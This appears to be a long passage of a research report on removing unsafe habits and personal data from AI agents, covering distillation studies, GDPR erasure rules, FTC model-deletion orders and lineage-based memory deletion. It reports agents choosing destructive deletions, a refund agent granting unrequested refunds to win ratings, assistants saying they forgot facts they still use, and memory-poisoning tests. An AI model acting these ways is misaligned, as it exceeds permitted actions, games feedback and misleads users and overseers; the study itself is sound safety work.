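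Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a behavior closer to the refund habit. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or writing reports. They removed every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "remove" or named a deletion tool. They then trained a student, based on the same Llama model, only on the remaining plans.

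The researchers then gave the student tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, such as handling a suspicious file. Its first action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from the training format, which taught the student to act at once instead of investigating. A control student, whose teacher had learned to archive or suspend things instead of deleting them, chose a destructive action in 6.9% of trials.

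The gap remained when the agents could investigate first and their actions took effect in a simulated system. The student destroyed something in 33.9% of these runs, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model. The student mostly obeyed when the instructions explicitly forbade deletion.

Filtering the plans more carefully did not make the students safer. Another model checked the plans that had passed the word filter in three runs and removed only one. The word filter may have passed on some of the habit, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, and the tasks that remained could reflect what the teacher tended to delete. Dang and colleagues couldn't establish how the students picked up the habit.

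The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three runs of the main experiment gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. With a Qwen student and a Llama teacher, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students was safer than the original Qwen. The researchers trained all the students with LoRA, so the habit might not have passed on if they had trained all the weights.

The shop's logs would probably have a weaker effect than the researchers' data. Dang and colleagues deliberately gave the teacher a strong habit and trained the student only on that teacher's data, while a company's training data usually comes from many sources. None of these experiments used a student that had already unlearned the trait. Such a student might be easier to influence, since unlearning often leaves much of the original behavior in the weights, but nobody seems to have tested this.

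Training a new model on a cleaned model's outputs can make the removed ability harder to recover. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained a randomly initialized model to imitate one that had undergone unlearning. The new model was slower to learn the removed ability than the model it imitated. Training on clean outputs did not give the same protection to a model that already had the ability, because the ability was still in its weights.

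There is no reliable way yet to clean an old model's outputs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) discusses a method that compares several datasets for the same task and suppresses traits found in only a few of them. The method doesn't stop a model from learning the trait from any single dataset, and it wouldn't help if all the logs came from the same old model.

The shop would do better to label each log with the version of the model that wrote it and leave the old model's outputs out of training. It would lose some useful examples, but it wouldn't have to guess which ones would pass on the habit. If it needs those examples, it should at least test how the trained model behaves in ambiguous situations, as Dang and colleagues advise. For the refund agent, that means sending it complaints from customers who haven't asked for their money back.

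## What erasure law asks for and what compliance has shown

The refund shop can decide how thoroughly to clear its old habit from caches, backups and logs, but it has less choice about the names, addresses and complaints in the same files. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives customers in the EU a right to have data about them erased.

### Who can ask, and what has to go

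Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can demand erasure from any organization that decides why and how to use their data. The person needs one of six grounds, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body through which Europe's privacy regulators coordinate, lists in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026):

- the organization no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for
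- it relied on the person's consent, the person has withdrawn it, and there is no other legal ground
- the person has successfully objected to the use, or objects to direct marketing
- the organization used the data unlawfully
- EU or national law requires it to erase them
- it collected them from a child, with consent, through an online service

The organization can refuse if it needs the data for one of five reasons: freedom of expression and information, a duty under EU or national law or an official task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims. Each exception covers only the data needed for that reason. If a customer asks the shop to erase everything, tax law may require it to keep the invoice for the kettle. The shop would find it much harder to justify keeping a profile entry about the customer's divorce.

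The shop has one month to respond, or up to three if it tells the customer it needs more time. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

If an organization has passed the data on, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name the recipients if the person asks. So if the shop sends customer profiles to a company that hosts its agent's memory, it must tell that company about the erasure. If the shop has published the data, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who are using the data.

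The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This covers a summary that paraphrases what a customer said. It probably also covers many embeddings, because Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered names and places from deleted vectors, and under EU law information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it.

### Personal data in model weights

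In 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, which would put it outside the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says not always, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters and someone may be able to extract them even if the model wasn't designed to reveal them.

A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, by questioning the model. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. They may therefore expect more of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees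 can use.

This resembles the recoverability measure that Lin and colleagues proposed, because one workable method is enough to fail the test. The main difference is that the Board excludes far-fetched methods. Fine-tuning an open model is not far-fetched, and Deeb and Roger showed that it can bring back facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. A regulator could reasonably decide that a model with this weakness still holds personal data, even if the data never appear in ordinary use.

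The opinion lists unlearning among the voluntary measures that can help a company justify its use of personal data. For example, a company could let people report that a model repeats their data, with steps to reproduce the problem, and then look for a suitable unlearning technique. The Board also mentions techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data after training. Suppression can therefore count in a company's favor, but it doesn't make the model anonymous if the data can still be extracted.

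If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, a regulator can order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, so the regulator has to weigh the risk to people and the seriousness of the violation against what is technically and financially feasible. The regulator may also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. According to the EDPB, Article 19 may require the developer to notify companies that use the model.

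Even if a model's weights are anonymous, the GDPR still applies to personal data that a company collects while running the model. That includes personal data in the agent's memories, chat logs and cached replies.

### Guidance on agents that remember

In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on AI agents. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that the UK's regulator had already published a similar analysis.

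The AEPD treats persistent memory as a significant compliance risk. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* summarizes the guidance as saying that companies should keep memory separate for different users and purposes, strictly limit how long it lasts, and design it so that they can find, correct and erase a person's data. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* adds that the AEPD wants organizations to keep their own memory apart from their users' memories and to be able to locate personal data in prompts and other intermediate material.

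These recommendations address the derived memories that ordinary deletion misses. If each customer has a separate memory, a diagnosis one customer mentions can't end up in a summary about another, and the shop knows where to look when that customer asks for erasure. But the shop's most valuable memories are general lessons drawn from thousands of customers. Separating those lessons from user memory helps only if they contain nothing that identifies a customer, and to check that, the shop would need a record of each lesson's sources.

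### What regulators found in 2025

Throughout 2025, 32 authorities investigated how organizations handle erasure requests. They contacted 7,943 organizations and received 764 answers, including 431 from the public sector and 325 from private companies. Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance average, and a few rated it high.

The EDPB identified seven recurring problems: missing procedures, poor staff training, too little information for the public, misuse of the exceptions, unclear retention periods, backups, and weak anonymization. Seventeen authorities found organizations whose procedure for erasure requests was missing, incomplete, or rarely reviewed. Some organizations couldn't locate all the data that a request covered. One assumed that emails were exempt. Others treated closing an account or deleting an app as erasure, although the data stayed in their internal systems.

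Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organizations excluded backups from erasure requests by default, without giving a reason, or waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. It is unclear how long they may wait, and the Board is considering guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. The Board accepts that editing a backup is not always advisable, because organizations need intact copies after an attack such as ransomware. When they leave a backup unedited, they should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system they restore from it. The same precaution would stop the shop's April backup from bringing back its deleted refund episodes.

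Many organizations anonymize data instead of deleting it, often to keep using it for statistics. This is lawful if nobody can identify the person any longer. However, several authorities found organizations that had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Some large organizations used weak masking, while some mid-sized ones used strong methods.

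Some organizations also had good practices, such as using software that automatically records each deletion or sending their own staff fake requests to test whether they follow the procedure. The Board recommends that organizations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it.

The results probably overstate the organizations' compliance. Many authorities made the questionnaire voluntary, and four of the authorities that contacted the most organizations got response rates between 0.6% and 14%. The Board suggests that some organizations may not have responded because they had no procedure or feared an investigation. Much of the evidence is also self-reported, although some authorities checked the organizations' documents and nine conducted formal investigations. Most of the organizations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so their procedures went untested in that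 period.

The action dealt with erasure in general, not AI agents specifically. But an organization that can't find a customer's emails is unlikely to find a language model's paraphrase of them in a memory store. Enforcement has sometimes been mild. Among the cases in the report, the Dutch authority fined a company 6,000 euros for ignoring requests, and the Finnish authority fined a parking company 75,000 euros, which a court later reduced to 70,000, for violations that included keeping data it no longer needed.

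### Must erasure be verifiable and irreversible?

Chakraborttii and colleagues, in their work on soft deletion, write that the Board's Guidelines 05/2019 require erasure to be "verifiable and irreversible" and to reach every storage layer, including backups. If this were right, only marking a vector as deleted would plainly break the rules.

The guidelines contain no such requirement. Chakraborttii and colleagues cite them as guidelines "on the right to erasure", but the actual title is *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). They apply only to search engines and deal with requests to remove links from the results for searches of a person's name. The EDPB explains that this removal does not completely erase the data, which stay on the original website and in the search engine's index and cache. Full erasure from the index is necessary only in exceptional cases,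 such as when a search engine ignores a publisher's instructions not to index a page.

Parts of the claim have better support elsewhere. The GDPR requires organizations to show that they comply, and the Board's 2026 report recommends verifying erasure, though its recommendations are not binding. The report also cites a case in which the EU's Court of Justice said that erasing exam scripts means destroying them. The Board's position on backups is more flexible than the paper suggests.

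Soft deletion is still legally risky when the law requires the shop to erase a customer's data. If someone with access to the disk can turn the remaining vector back into the customer's name, the shop has hidden the data from its searches but still holds them. This argument rests on Article 17 itself rather than the guidelines.

### US orders to delete models

The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 17, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models as well as data. It does this through settlements that become binding orders.

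| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | A photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos after users deactivated their accounts | Those photos, face embeddings made without consent, and models or algorithms developed with users' biometric data |
| WW International, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The children's data and algorithms built from them |
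| Ring, 2023 | Staff could watch customers' private videos, and the company used videos to train algorithms without consent | Data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition in its stores falsely flagged customers as shoplifters | The images, and algorithms or other products developed from them |
| Avast, 2024 | The company sold users' browsing data after promising to protect their privacy | The browsing data that it had passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and products or algorithms derived from them |

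These orders avoid the hardest problem in unlearning. Everalbum didn't have to show that a model had forgotten particular faces, because it had to delete any model developed even partly with the data. Deleting a model is more reliable than trying to remove the influence of some photos, but it can cost far more. Deleting a large language model trained on trillions of words because of a small amount of unlawful data would be drastic.

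An order's wording also determines which copies it reaches. In Everalbum's case, the definition that covered models did not mention embeddings, so the FTC listed face embeddings separately. An order about an AI agent would need to name memories, summaries and cached answers, or use a broad term such as "products derived from the data". Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received its images to delete them, much as Article 19 would require.

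Everalbum had to confirm the deletions in writing, under penalty of perjury. It also had to file a sworn compliance report a year later and provide further information if the FTC asked. The order did not require an outside expert to inspect the company's systems, and the FTC does not seem to have published any technical test of whether the models were gone. The risk of serious penalties for a false statement encourages honesty, but an honest manager may not know about a copy in an old backup or a second model trained on the first one's output.

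### When a company has to keep what users deleted

Sometimes another legal duty prevents deletion. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered it to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence.

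The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of OpenAI's API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions or business customers whose agreements prevent OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

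OpenAI said it stored the logs separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them. If so, a deleted chat couldn't influence ChatGPT's answers, and a user couldn't have found out by asking ChatGPT that OpenAI still had a copy.

The GDPR's exceptions to erasure also don't clearly cover a foreign court order. The exception for legal duties applies only to duties under EU or member-state law, so a US order doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims seems a better fit, but it covers only data that the company needs for the case. It would be hard to argue that a newspaper's copyright lawsuit requires keeping all users' deleted chats.

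The EU's AI Act creates a more predictable conflict. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically so that people can trace problems and monitor the system. The system's provider and the organization using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems built into products. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk,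 but an agent that screens the shop's job applicants would.

If a rejected applicant then asks for erasure, the shop can keep the log entries that the AI Act requires, but the exception doesn't cover the agent's profile of the applicant or a second copy of the interview in its memory. The shop could reduce the conflict by logging what the agent did and which records it used, without copying the applicant's full answers into every entry.

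When an organization lawfully refuses erasure, the EDPB recommends measures such as separating the data from other systems or restricting their use. For an agent, this should mean that retained logs, such as those kept as evidence, stay out of its searches and future training data.

### Unsafe behavior has no one to request its removal

Most erasure law depends on a person requesting deletion. For example, a customer gives a shop their name, the shop searches for records about them, and the law defines which of those records the shop must delete. The search may be difficult, but the name gives the shop a starting point, and the customer can complain if the shop does nothing.

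No comparable list exists for the refund habit. It may be spread across thousands of episodes, most of which look like good service, as well as a general summary and the model's weights. The shop has to decide which records encourage unrequested refunds, and reasonable people could disagree about some of them. Article 17 gives nobody a right to demand the habit's removal, and customers have little reason to complain about refunds they didn't ask for.

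Erasing personal data can leave the habit unchanged. If the shop removes every name, address and order number from its refund episodes so that nobody can identify the customers, the episodes may fall outside the GDPR. The agent could still learn from them how to grant an unrequested refund and earn five stars. If a customer instead wins an erasure request, the shop deletes only one example out of several thousand. Similarly, deleting the scientists' names from a hazardous biology paper in a retrieval store leaves its instructions intact.

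Deletion can also make bad conduct harder to fix. Someone investigating the refund habit needs old logs to learn when it began and which ratings reinforced it. The AI Act requires logs partly for this kind of investigation. Privacy law generally favors keeping less data, so a company that deletes logs quickly may protect its customers' data but also lose evidence of how its agent treated them.

Regulators can still act on harmful conduct without a request from a particular person. The FTC's case against Rite Aid was about what the company's system did as well as how the company had collected the images. The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the images and algorithms and banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, but didn't ask it to train the false accusations out of its model. That remedy can work when a company can do without the system, but it gives no standard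 for judging whether a company has removed one behavior from an agent it wants to keep.

The shop can still borrow some methods from data protection. It can map every store that the agent reads, tell anyone running a copy of the old model to replace it, reapply deletions after restoring a backup, and keep proof of what it deleted. But that proof is only part of the evidence needed to show that the habit is gone. Even complete records would cover only the episodes on the shop's list, and the agent could have learned to give refunds from an episode that nobody thought to include.

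## Deleting a record together with everything derived from it

Software can build much of a deletion list if it logs which records were in the agent's context each time the agent writes a memory.

### The lineage graph

In an example from *Forget the Lineage*, Alice tells her assistant on Monday that her new door code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact about the code. On Tuesday it uses the summary to write a profile. The paper treats each item as a point in a graph. Arrows lead to each item from its parents, the items it came from. Alice's message has no parents, so it is a source. The summary, the fact and the profile are its descendants.

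To forget a set of items Φ, the system has to remove

Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {every item with an ancestor in Φ}

Once the graph exists, the software can easily find these items by starting at Alice's message and following the arrows. But it has to record the arrows when the agent writes each item. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that has summarized its records without tracking which ones each summary came from has already lost the lineage it would need to follow.

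### Which items count as parents

*Forget the Lineage* compares two rules for deciding what an item was derived from. The sound rule counts everything in the model's context when it wrote the item, including new messages, recent conversation and retrieved memories. The attributed rule counts only the likely sources, which in the experiments were the three items in the context whose embeddings were closest to the new item's.

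The sound rule guarantees that Alice's message did not influence any item left after the deletion. What a model writes depends only on its context, its weights and chance, and if an item is not a descendant of the message, neither the message nor anything derived from it was in the context when the model wrote the item. The attributed rule doesn't guarantee this, because a summary can include one detail from a message that it otherwise doesn't resemble.

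*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first takes all descendants of a deleted item out of use. It then rebuilds what it can from the surviving records and puts back only the new versions that pass its checks. This leaves no affected item in use if the graph showing which items were derived from which is complete. But one missing arrow in the graph can hide a whole branch of descendants. When the researchers dropped 1% of the arrows, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they dropped 5%, 61.8% did.

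### Assistants that only say they have forgotten

In August 2026, Ohrimenko tested deletion in three consumer assistants. ChatGPT mentioned a fact again right after the user had asked it to forget that fact. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it would not keep it, but later referred to the fact because it was still in the chat history.

With Gemini, the user said they lived in Paris, asked about the area, and then deleted the messages that mentioned Paris. Gemini's other replies still mentioned the Seine and the Louvre. When the user asked for help with a job application that included a preferred city, Gemini wrote Paris. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

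Ohrimenko's remedy is DeLLM, a program that sits between the user and the model. For each new message, it retrieves up to five earlier messages with similar embeddings and shows the model no other earlier messages. It then records that the reply was derived from the new message and the retrieved ones. When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages and removes them, along with everything derived from them directly or indirectly.

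Limiting the context to a few messages keeps the number of descendants small. But many chatbots always include the latest exchange, which makes each reply a descendant of the one before it, so deleting one message would mean deleting every later reply.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each of whom told the assistant ten facts about themselves and later asked it to delete one. The table shows how often the assistant answered correctly. The system with ordinary memory kept the whole conversation and was instructed to remove things on request.

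| Model and system | Deleted fact, before the request | Deleted fact, after | Other facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano, ordinary memory | 100% | 96% | 99.7% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |
| gpt-5-nano, ordinary memory | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| gpt-5-nano, DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |

The same models with no memory got 1% and 1.7%, so DeLLM removed nearly everything. It also came close to the no-memory level when the user supplied TOFU's facts about fictitious authors and then asked to delete some of them.

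The small context lowered accuracy on one test and raised it on another. On questions about long conversations between people, gpt-4.1-nano answered 79% correctly with DeLLM and 84% with the full history. On the TOFU facts, it answered 89% correctly with DeLLM and 68% with the full history, probably because DeLLM's context contained less irrelevant text.

Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message similar enough to the request, without using a graph. To forget as much as DeLLM did, this method had to delete so many messages that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%. However, this method also put the whole conversation in the model's context every time, which gave each reply more chances to repeat the deleted fact. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of DeLLM's advantage came from the graph and how much came from its smaller context.

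The requests in these tests were easy to match because they specified the statement to delete. If a user who wrote "I live in Paris" asks the assistant to forget where they live, it should also delete "I usually run next to river Seine". But no arrow connects the two statements, because the user wrote both instead of the system deriving one from the other. Ohrimenko suggests that the system show users everything it is about to delete and ask them to confirm.

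### Keys that depend on other keys

DeLLM removes records from the store that the model uses, but not copies in backups or on disk. Mem0's delete function even copies the old text into a history table. In a test with 60 messages, *Forget the Lineage* found six secrets in that table after Mem0 had deleted every matching memory.

With cryptographic erasure, the operator destroys the key to encrypted data and doesn't have to find such copies. But if each item has its own key, destroying the key to Alice's message would leave the summary readable.

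Linera, the system introduced in *Forget the Lineage*, computes the key of each derived item partly from the keys of its parents:

key of a source = F(S, t)

key of a derived item = H(k₁, …, kₘ, F(S, t))

S is the store's secret, t is the item's random label, and k₁ to kₘ are the parents' keys. H is a one-way function that mixes its inputs into a new key. F computes a value from the secret and a label, and the operator can "puncture" the secret at one label. The punctured secret still produces the value for every other label, but nobody can use it to compute the value for the punctured label.

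Puncturing works because the secret starts as one random number at the top of a tree. Hashing a number produces the two numbers below it, and each 32-bit label gives the path to one leaf. To remove a leaf, the software deletes the top number and keeps only the numbers that branch off the path to that leaf, at most 32 of them. These are enough to compute every other leaf, but not the removed one, because nobody can run the hash backward.

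When Alice asks the assistant to forget her message, Linera punctures the secret at that message's label. Nobody can then compute the message's key or the keys of the summary and the fact, which depend on it. The profile also becomes unreadable because its key depends on the summary's. Linera also encrypts embeddings in groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members.

The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B write memories from ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets, such as door codes. They then deleted the messages that stated the secrets and gave an attacker every file and all the current keys.

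| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| A separate key for each period (epoch keys) | 67 |
| Linera with the attributed rule | 13 |
| Linera with the sound rule | 0 |

"Recovered" here also includes cases where the attacker used embeddings to pick the right sentence out of 100, or found only a readable memory that mentioned the topic. All 13 leaks under the attributed rule revealed only the topic. But with a separate key for each item, the attacker could read the exact secret in 60 cases because the model had copied it into a memory.

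The proof implies a zero for the sound rule, so the experiment is more useful for showing how badly the other methods do. Linera is also fast, taking about 9 milliseconds to handle a request to forget one item in a store of a million.

### Epoch key rotation

The epoch keys in the table come from a proposal by Chakraborttii and colleagues, who found that vector databases leave deleted vectors on disk. Each user has a key for the current period, or epoch. When the user requests deletion, the software encrypts the deleted vectors with this key, destroys the key and creates a new one for later data. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and attempts to reconstruct the text afterward recovered nothing.

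The software also signs a record of the user, the old and new epochs, and the time. An auditor can check that nobody has altered the record, but the signature can't prove that the operator destroyed every copy of the key.

Chakraborttii and colleagues acknowledge that the SQLite database can leave deleted keys on disk, so the operator should keep keys in separate, protected hardware. Anyone who copied the vectors before the rotation can still read them. The encrypted vectors also stay in the index as noise, and in one test the share of correct results among the top ten fell from 100% to 90.4%.

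The main weakness of epoch key rotation for agent memory is that it doesn't track which records were derived from which. *Forget the Lineage* tested a version in which each key covered five sessions. After a deletion, the software re-encrypted everything else from those sessions with a new key, including summaries that repeated the deleted secret.

Rotation works better when a customer closes their account. The operator can then destroy all of that customer's keys, which also makes derived memories unreadable if the operator encrypted them with the same keys and never combined several customers' data in one summary.

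### How many memories are lost

The sound rule also deletes items that had the forgotten message in their context but made no use of it. Suppose a memory has f sources among its ancestors and users delete a random fraction p of all sources. Each source survives with probability 1 − p, and the memory survives only if all of its sources do:

probability of survival ≈ (1 − p)^f

If users delete 1% of sources, the system loses about 4% of memories with four sources (1 − 0.99⁴) and about 73% of those with 130.

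A memory can easily have that many sources if the model summarizes whole sessions and also reads older summaries, because each older summary adds all its own sources. In the test with Qwen2.5-7B, memories written this way had 181.5 sources on average. Deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of these memories, close to the 77.2% predicted by applying the formula to each memory separately.

Real deletion requests are probably less scattered than this. Someone who wants to remove one topic will mostly delete messages from the same few conversations. These messages share many descendants, so fewer memories should be lost than if the same number of messages were deleted at random.

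An operator can reduce the loss by having the model write memories from smaller pieces of conversation. The researchers gave it four consecutive messages at a time and no older memories. They also tested re-derivation, in which the model rewrites the lost memories from the surviving messages. The table's answer scores measure word overlap with the correct answers (F1), only on questions whose evidence survived.

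| Result | Whole sessions | Four-message windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average sources per memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost after deleting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories lost after deleting 10% | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before any deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deleting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Same, after re-derivation | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deleting 10% | 2.0 | 26.6 |
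| Same, after re-derivation | 27.3 | 31.9 |

Small windows gave better answers even before any deletion. Re-derivation restored the scores in every case, but it requires the operator to keep the original messages. After the 1% deletion, it also required rewriting 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes. With small windows, the model had to rewrite only 57 short passages.

However, the model copied more of the planted secrets word for word with small windows (68 of 71, compared with 60), so deleting only the original message would be even less effective. The questions also mostly test whether the agent can recall facts. A memory written from four messages can't contain a lesson drawn from hundreds of conversations, and such lessons are much of what the refund shop wants from its agent's memory.

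Existing products may need changes before they can use the sound rule. By default, Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory. When the researchers added Linera to Mem0 in the 60-message test, forgetting the secrets left only 3 of 130 memories.

If a session is still running, the operator can instead rewind it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, restore the agent's state from just before the unwanted information arrived and then replay the rest of the session without it. If the session has T steps and the information arrived at step τ, they prove that exact forgetting can require recomputing

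T − τ + 1 steps

Removing a secret that arrived at step 90 of 100 would therefore require replaying 11 steps instead of 100. Like the sound rule, the paper's proof treats everything the agent produced after that point as affected, unless someone can trace the secret's influence token by token. In the paper's tests, replay removed the information as well as a full restart did and recomputed up to nine times fewer tokens. Replay can't undo actions outside the system, such as an email the agent has already sent.

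### What lineage cannot reach

*Forget the Lineage* states three limits that no storage system can remove. The model's weights may contain the fact. Another source may repeat it, for example if Alice mentions her door code again in a different chat. And someone may have copied it out of the system before Alice asked to have it deleted.

The guarantee also depends on the software recording everything that enters the context. If a tool reads the memory some other way, some arrows will be missing. Linera leaves the graph itself unencrypted, so a thief could count a forgotten message's descendants but not read them.

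Zhao and colleagues tested an agent with outdated information in both its weights and its stored records. The agent used a trained adapter, and they measured how well the adapter suppressed the forgotten material and how often the agent still acted on outdated information.

| Repair | Suppression in the adapter | Actions using outdated information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unlearning only | 85.7% | 83.4% |
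| Cleaning the store only | 12.5% | 0% |
| Both | 86.4% | 0% |

This is good evidence that an operator has to both unlearn and clean the store, because unlearning did little about the stored records and cleaning did little about the adapter. However, the test covered only one adapter, and the zeros again depend on the graph being complete.

### Choosing which refund episodes to delete

The refund shop can start by searching its payment records for refunds that no customer requested. This search will miss conversations in which the agent hinted at a refund until the customer asked for one. It will also miss harmless-looking episodes, like the reasonable conversations that misled the agents Liang and colleagues tested.

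The shop could also start with a refund that should not have happened and look for the memories that led to it. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) replay a harmful event several times, leaving out a different retrieved memory each time, and measure how much the harm decreases. They combine this measure with a second score that identifies memories that contradict similar ones, then delete the memories with the highest combined scores.

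They tested this on malicious memories they had planted. When these made up 20% of a question-answering agent's memory, the method reduced the attack's success rate with GPT-4o from 70% to 0%. At 25%, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time. In a shopping task, the method worked fully when 15% of the memories were malicious but hardly at all at 24%.

Tan and colleagues explain that once there are enough bad memories, removing one changes little because others lead to the same action, and none of them looks out of place. The shop could easily have this problem. If all four episodes its agent retrieves show unrequested refunds, leaving out any one of them may make no difference, and the shop would have to leave out whole groups instead.

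It should also run each replay more than once, because the agent may act differently by chance. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) attributes a failure to a memory only if there is specific evidence, such as a reference to that memory in the agent's reasoning.

Even with a good list of bad episodes, the sound rule could delete far too much. Suppose a fifth of the stored episodes contain an unrequested refund and the agent retrieves four at random for each new customer. There is a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one of the four is bad. Many of the remaining new episodes would derive from a bad episode indirectly, through the episodes they retrieved, so the rule would soon cover almost everything the agent had stored since the habit began.

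This strictness makes sense for a door code because any trace of the code could reveal it. But if the agent read a bad example and still followed the refund policy, the new episode is harmless and may even be a useful example. The shop could take everything derived from the bad example out of use, restore the episodes that comply with the policy, and write a new summary from those.

The check would have to examine what the agent did. Zhao and colleagues tested weaker checks and found false-pass rates of 88.6% for one based only on an item's format and 29.8% for one based only on task performance.

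Encryption matters less here because the shop isn't trying to hide its refunds from a thief, but it could still help with the April backup. If the shop had used Linera, the deleted episodes in that backup would stay unreadable unless the engineer also restored the old secret.

If bad episodes are too common to separate from the good ones, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory. The shop would then lose everything its agent had learned since that version was saved.

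## Testing whether the whole system has forgotten

Once the refund shop has retrained its model and cleaned its stores, it must check that the agent no longer grants refunds nobody requested. Tests can show that this behavior remains much more easily than they can show that it is gone.

### What a test can disprove

Lin and colleagues propose counting removal as successful only if recoverability (Rec) stays below a small threshold and the agent remains nearly as useful for everything else. Rec is the highest average score for recovering the target across all permitted combinations of a way to run the agent and a way to question it. Without the usefulness condition, an agent could pass by refusing everything.

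Any real test covers only some of the permitted combinations, so the highest score it finds is a lower bound on Rec. One combination that clearly scores above the threshold disproves removal, but low scores on every tested combination don't establish it, because nobody can list every way of asking a question and an untested combination might score higher. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish erasure.

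Even for a tested combination, the number of tests limits what the shop can conclude. If the agent grants no unrequested refunds in n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 such tests, that upper limit is about 1%, so a shop that handles 50,000 complaints a year could still pay about 500 refunds that nobody requested.

The definition also averages over questions, which can hide a rare but complete failure. If an agent reveals one customer's address in full and protects 199 others, its average score is only 0.5%. For personal data, applying the threshold to each person separately would make more sense.

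### The same questions before and after deletion

A question is useful in such a test only if the system could answer it before the removal. In *Deletion Isn't Enough*, Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026) therefore ask the same questions with the system in three states: with all documents in place, after deleting some documents and rebuilding the index, and with a filter that leaves those documents in the index but keeps them out of the search results.

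The test covered one simple system, in which a keyword search passed ten Wikipedia results to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It included 1,000 questions about facts from the removed pages and 8,268 control questions about other pages.

| Measure | Before | After deletion | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the system disclosed the removed fact | 17.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Questions it declined to answer | 12.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
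| Answers that cited a source | 64.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Retrieval quality on permitted questions | 52.3 | 52.7 | 40.4 |

Retrieval quality here is the mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 100 if the right page comes first in the results, 50 if it comes second, 33 if it comes third, and so on.

Deletion and filtering both greatly reduced disclosure, and the difference between 0.5% and 1.0% is within the margin of error. However, refusals count as no disclosure, and they rose by about as much as disclosure fell, so they could account for most of the improvement. Llama's training data probably included many of these facts. The researchers instructed the system to decline when no permitted page supported an answer, and someone who removed that instruction might recover more of the facts. Tavakoli and Sanderson describe a case in which the system gives a person's removed birthplace even though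 the search returns only permitted pages.

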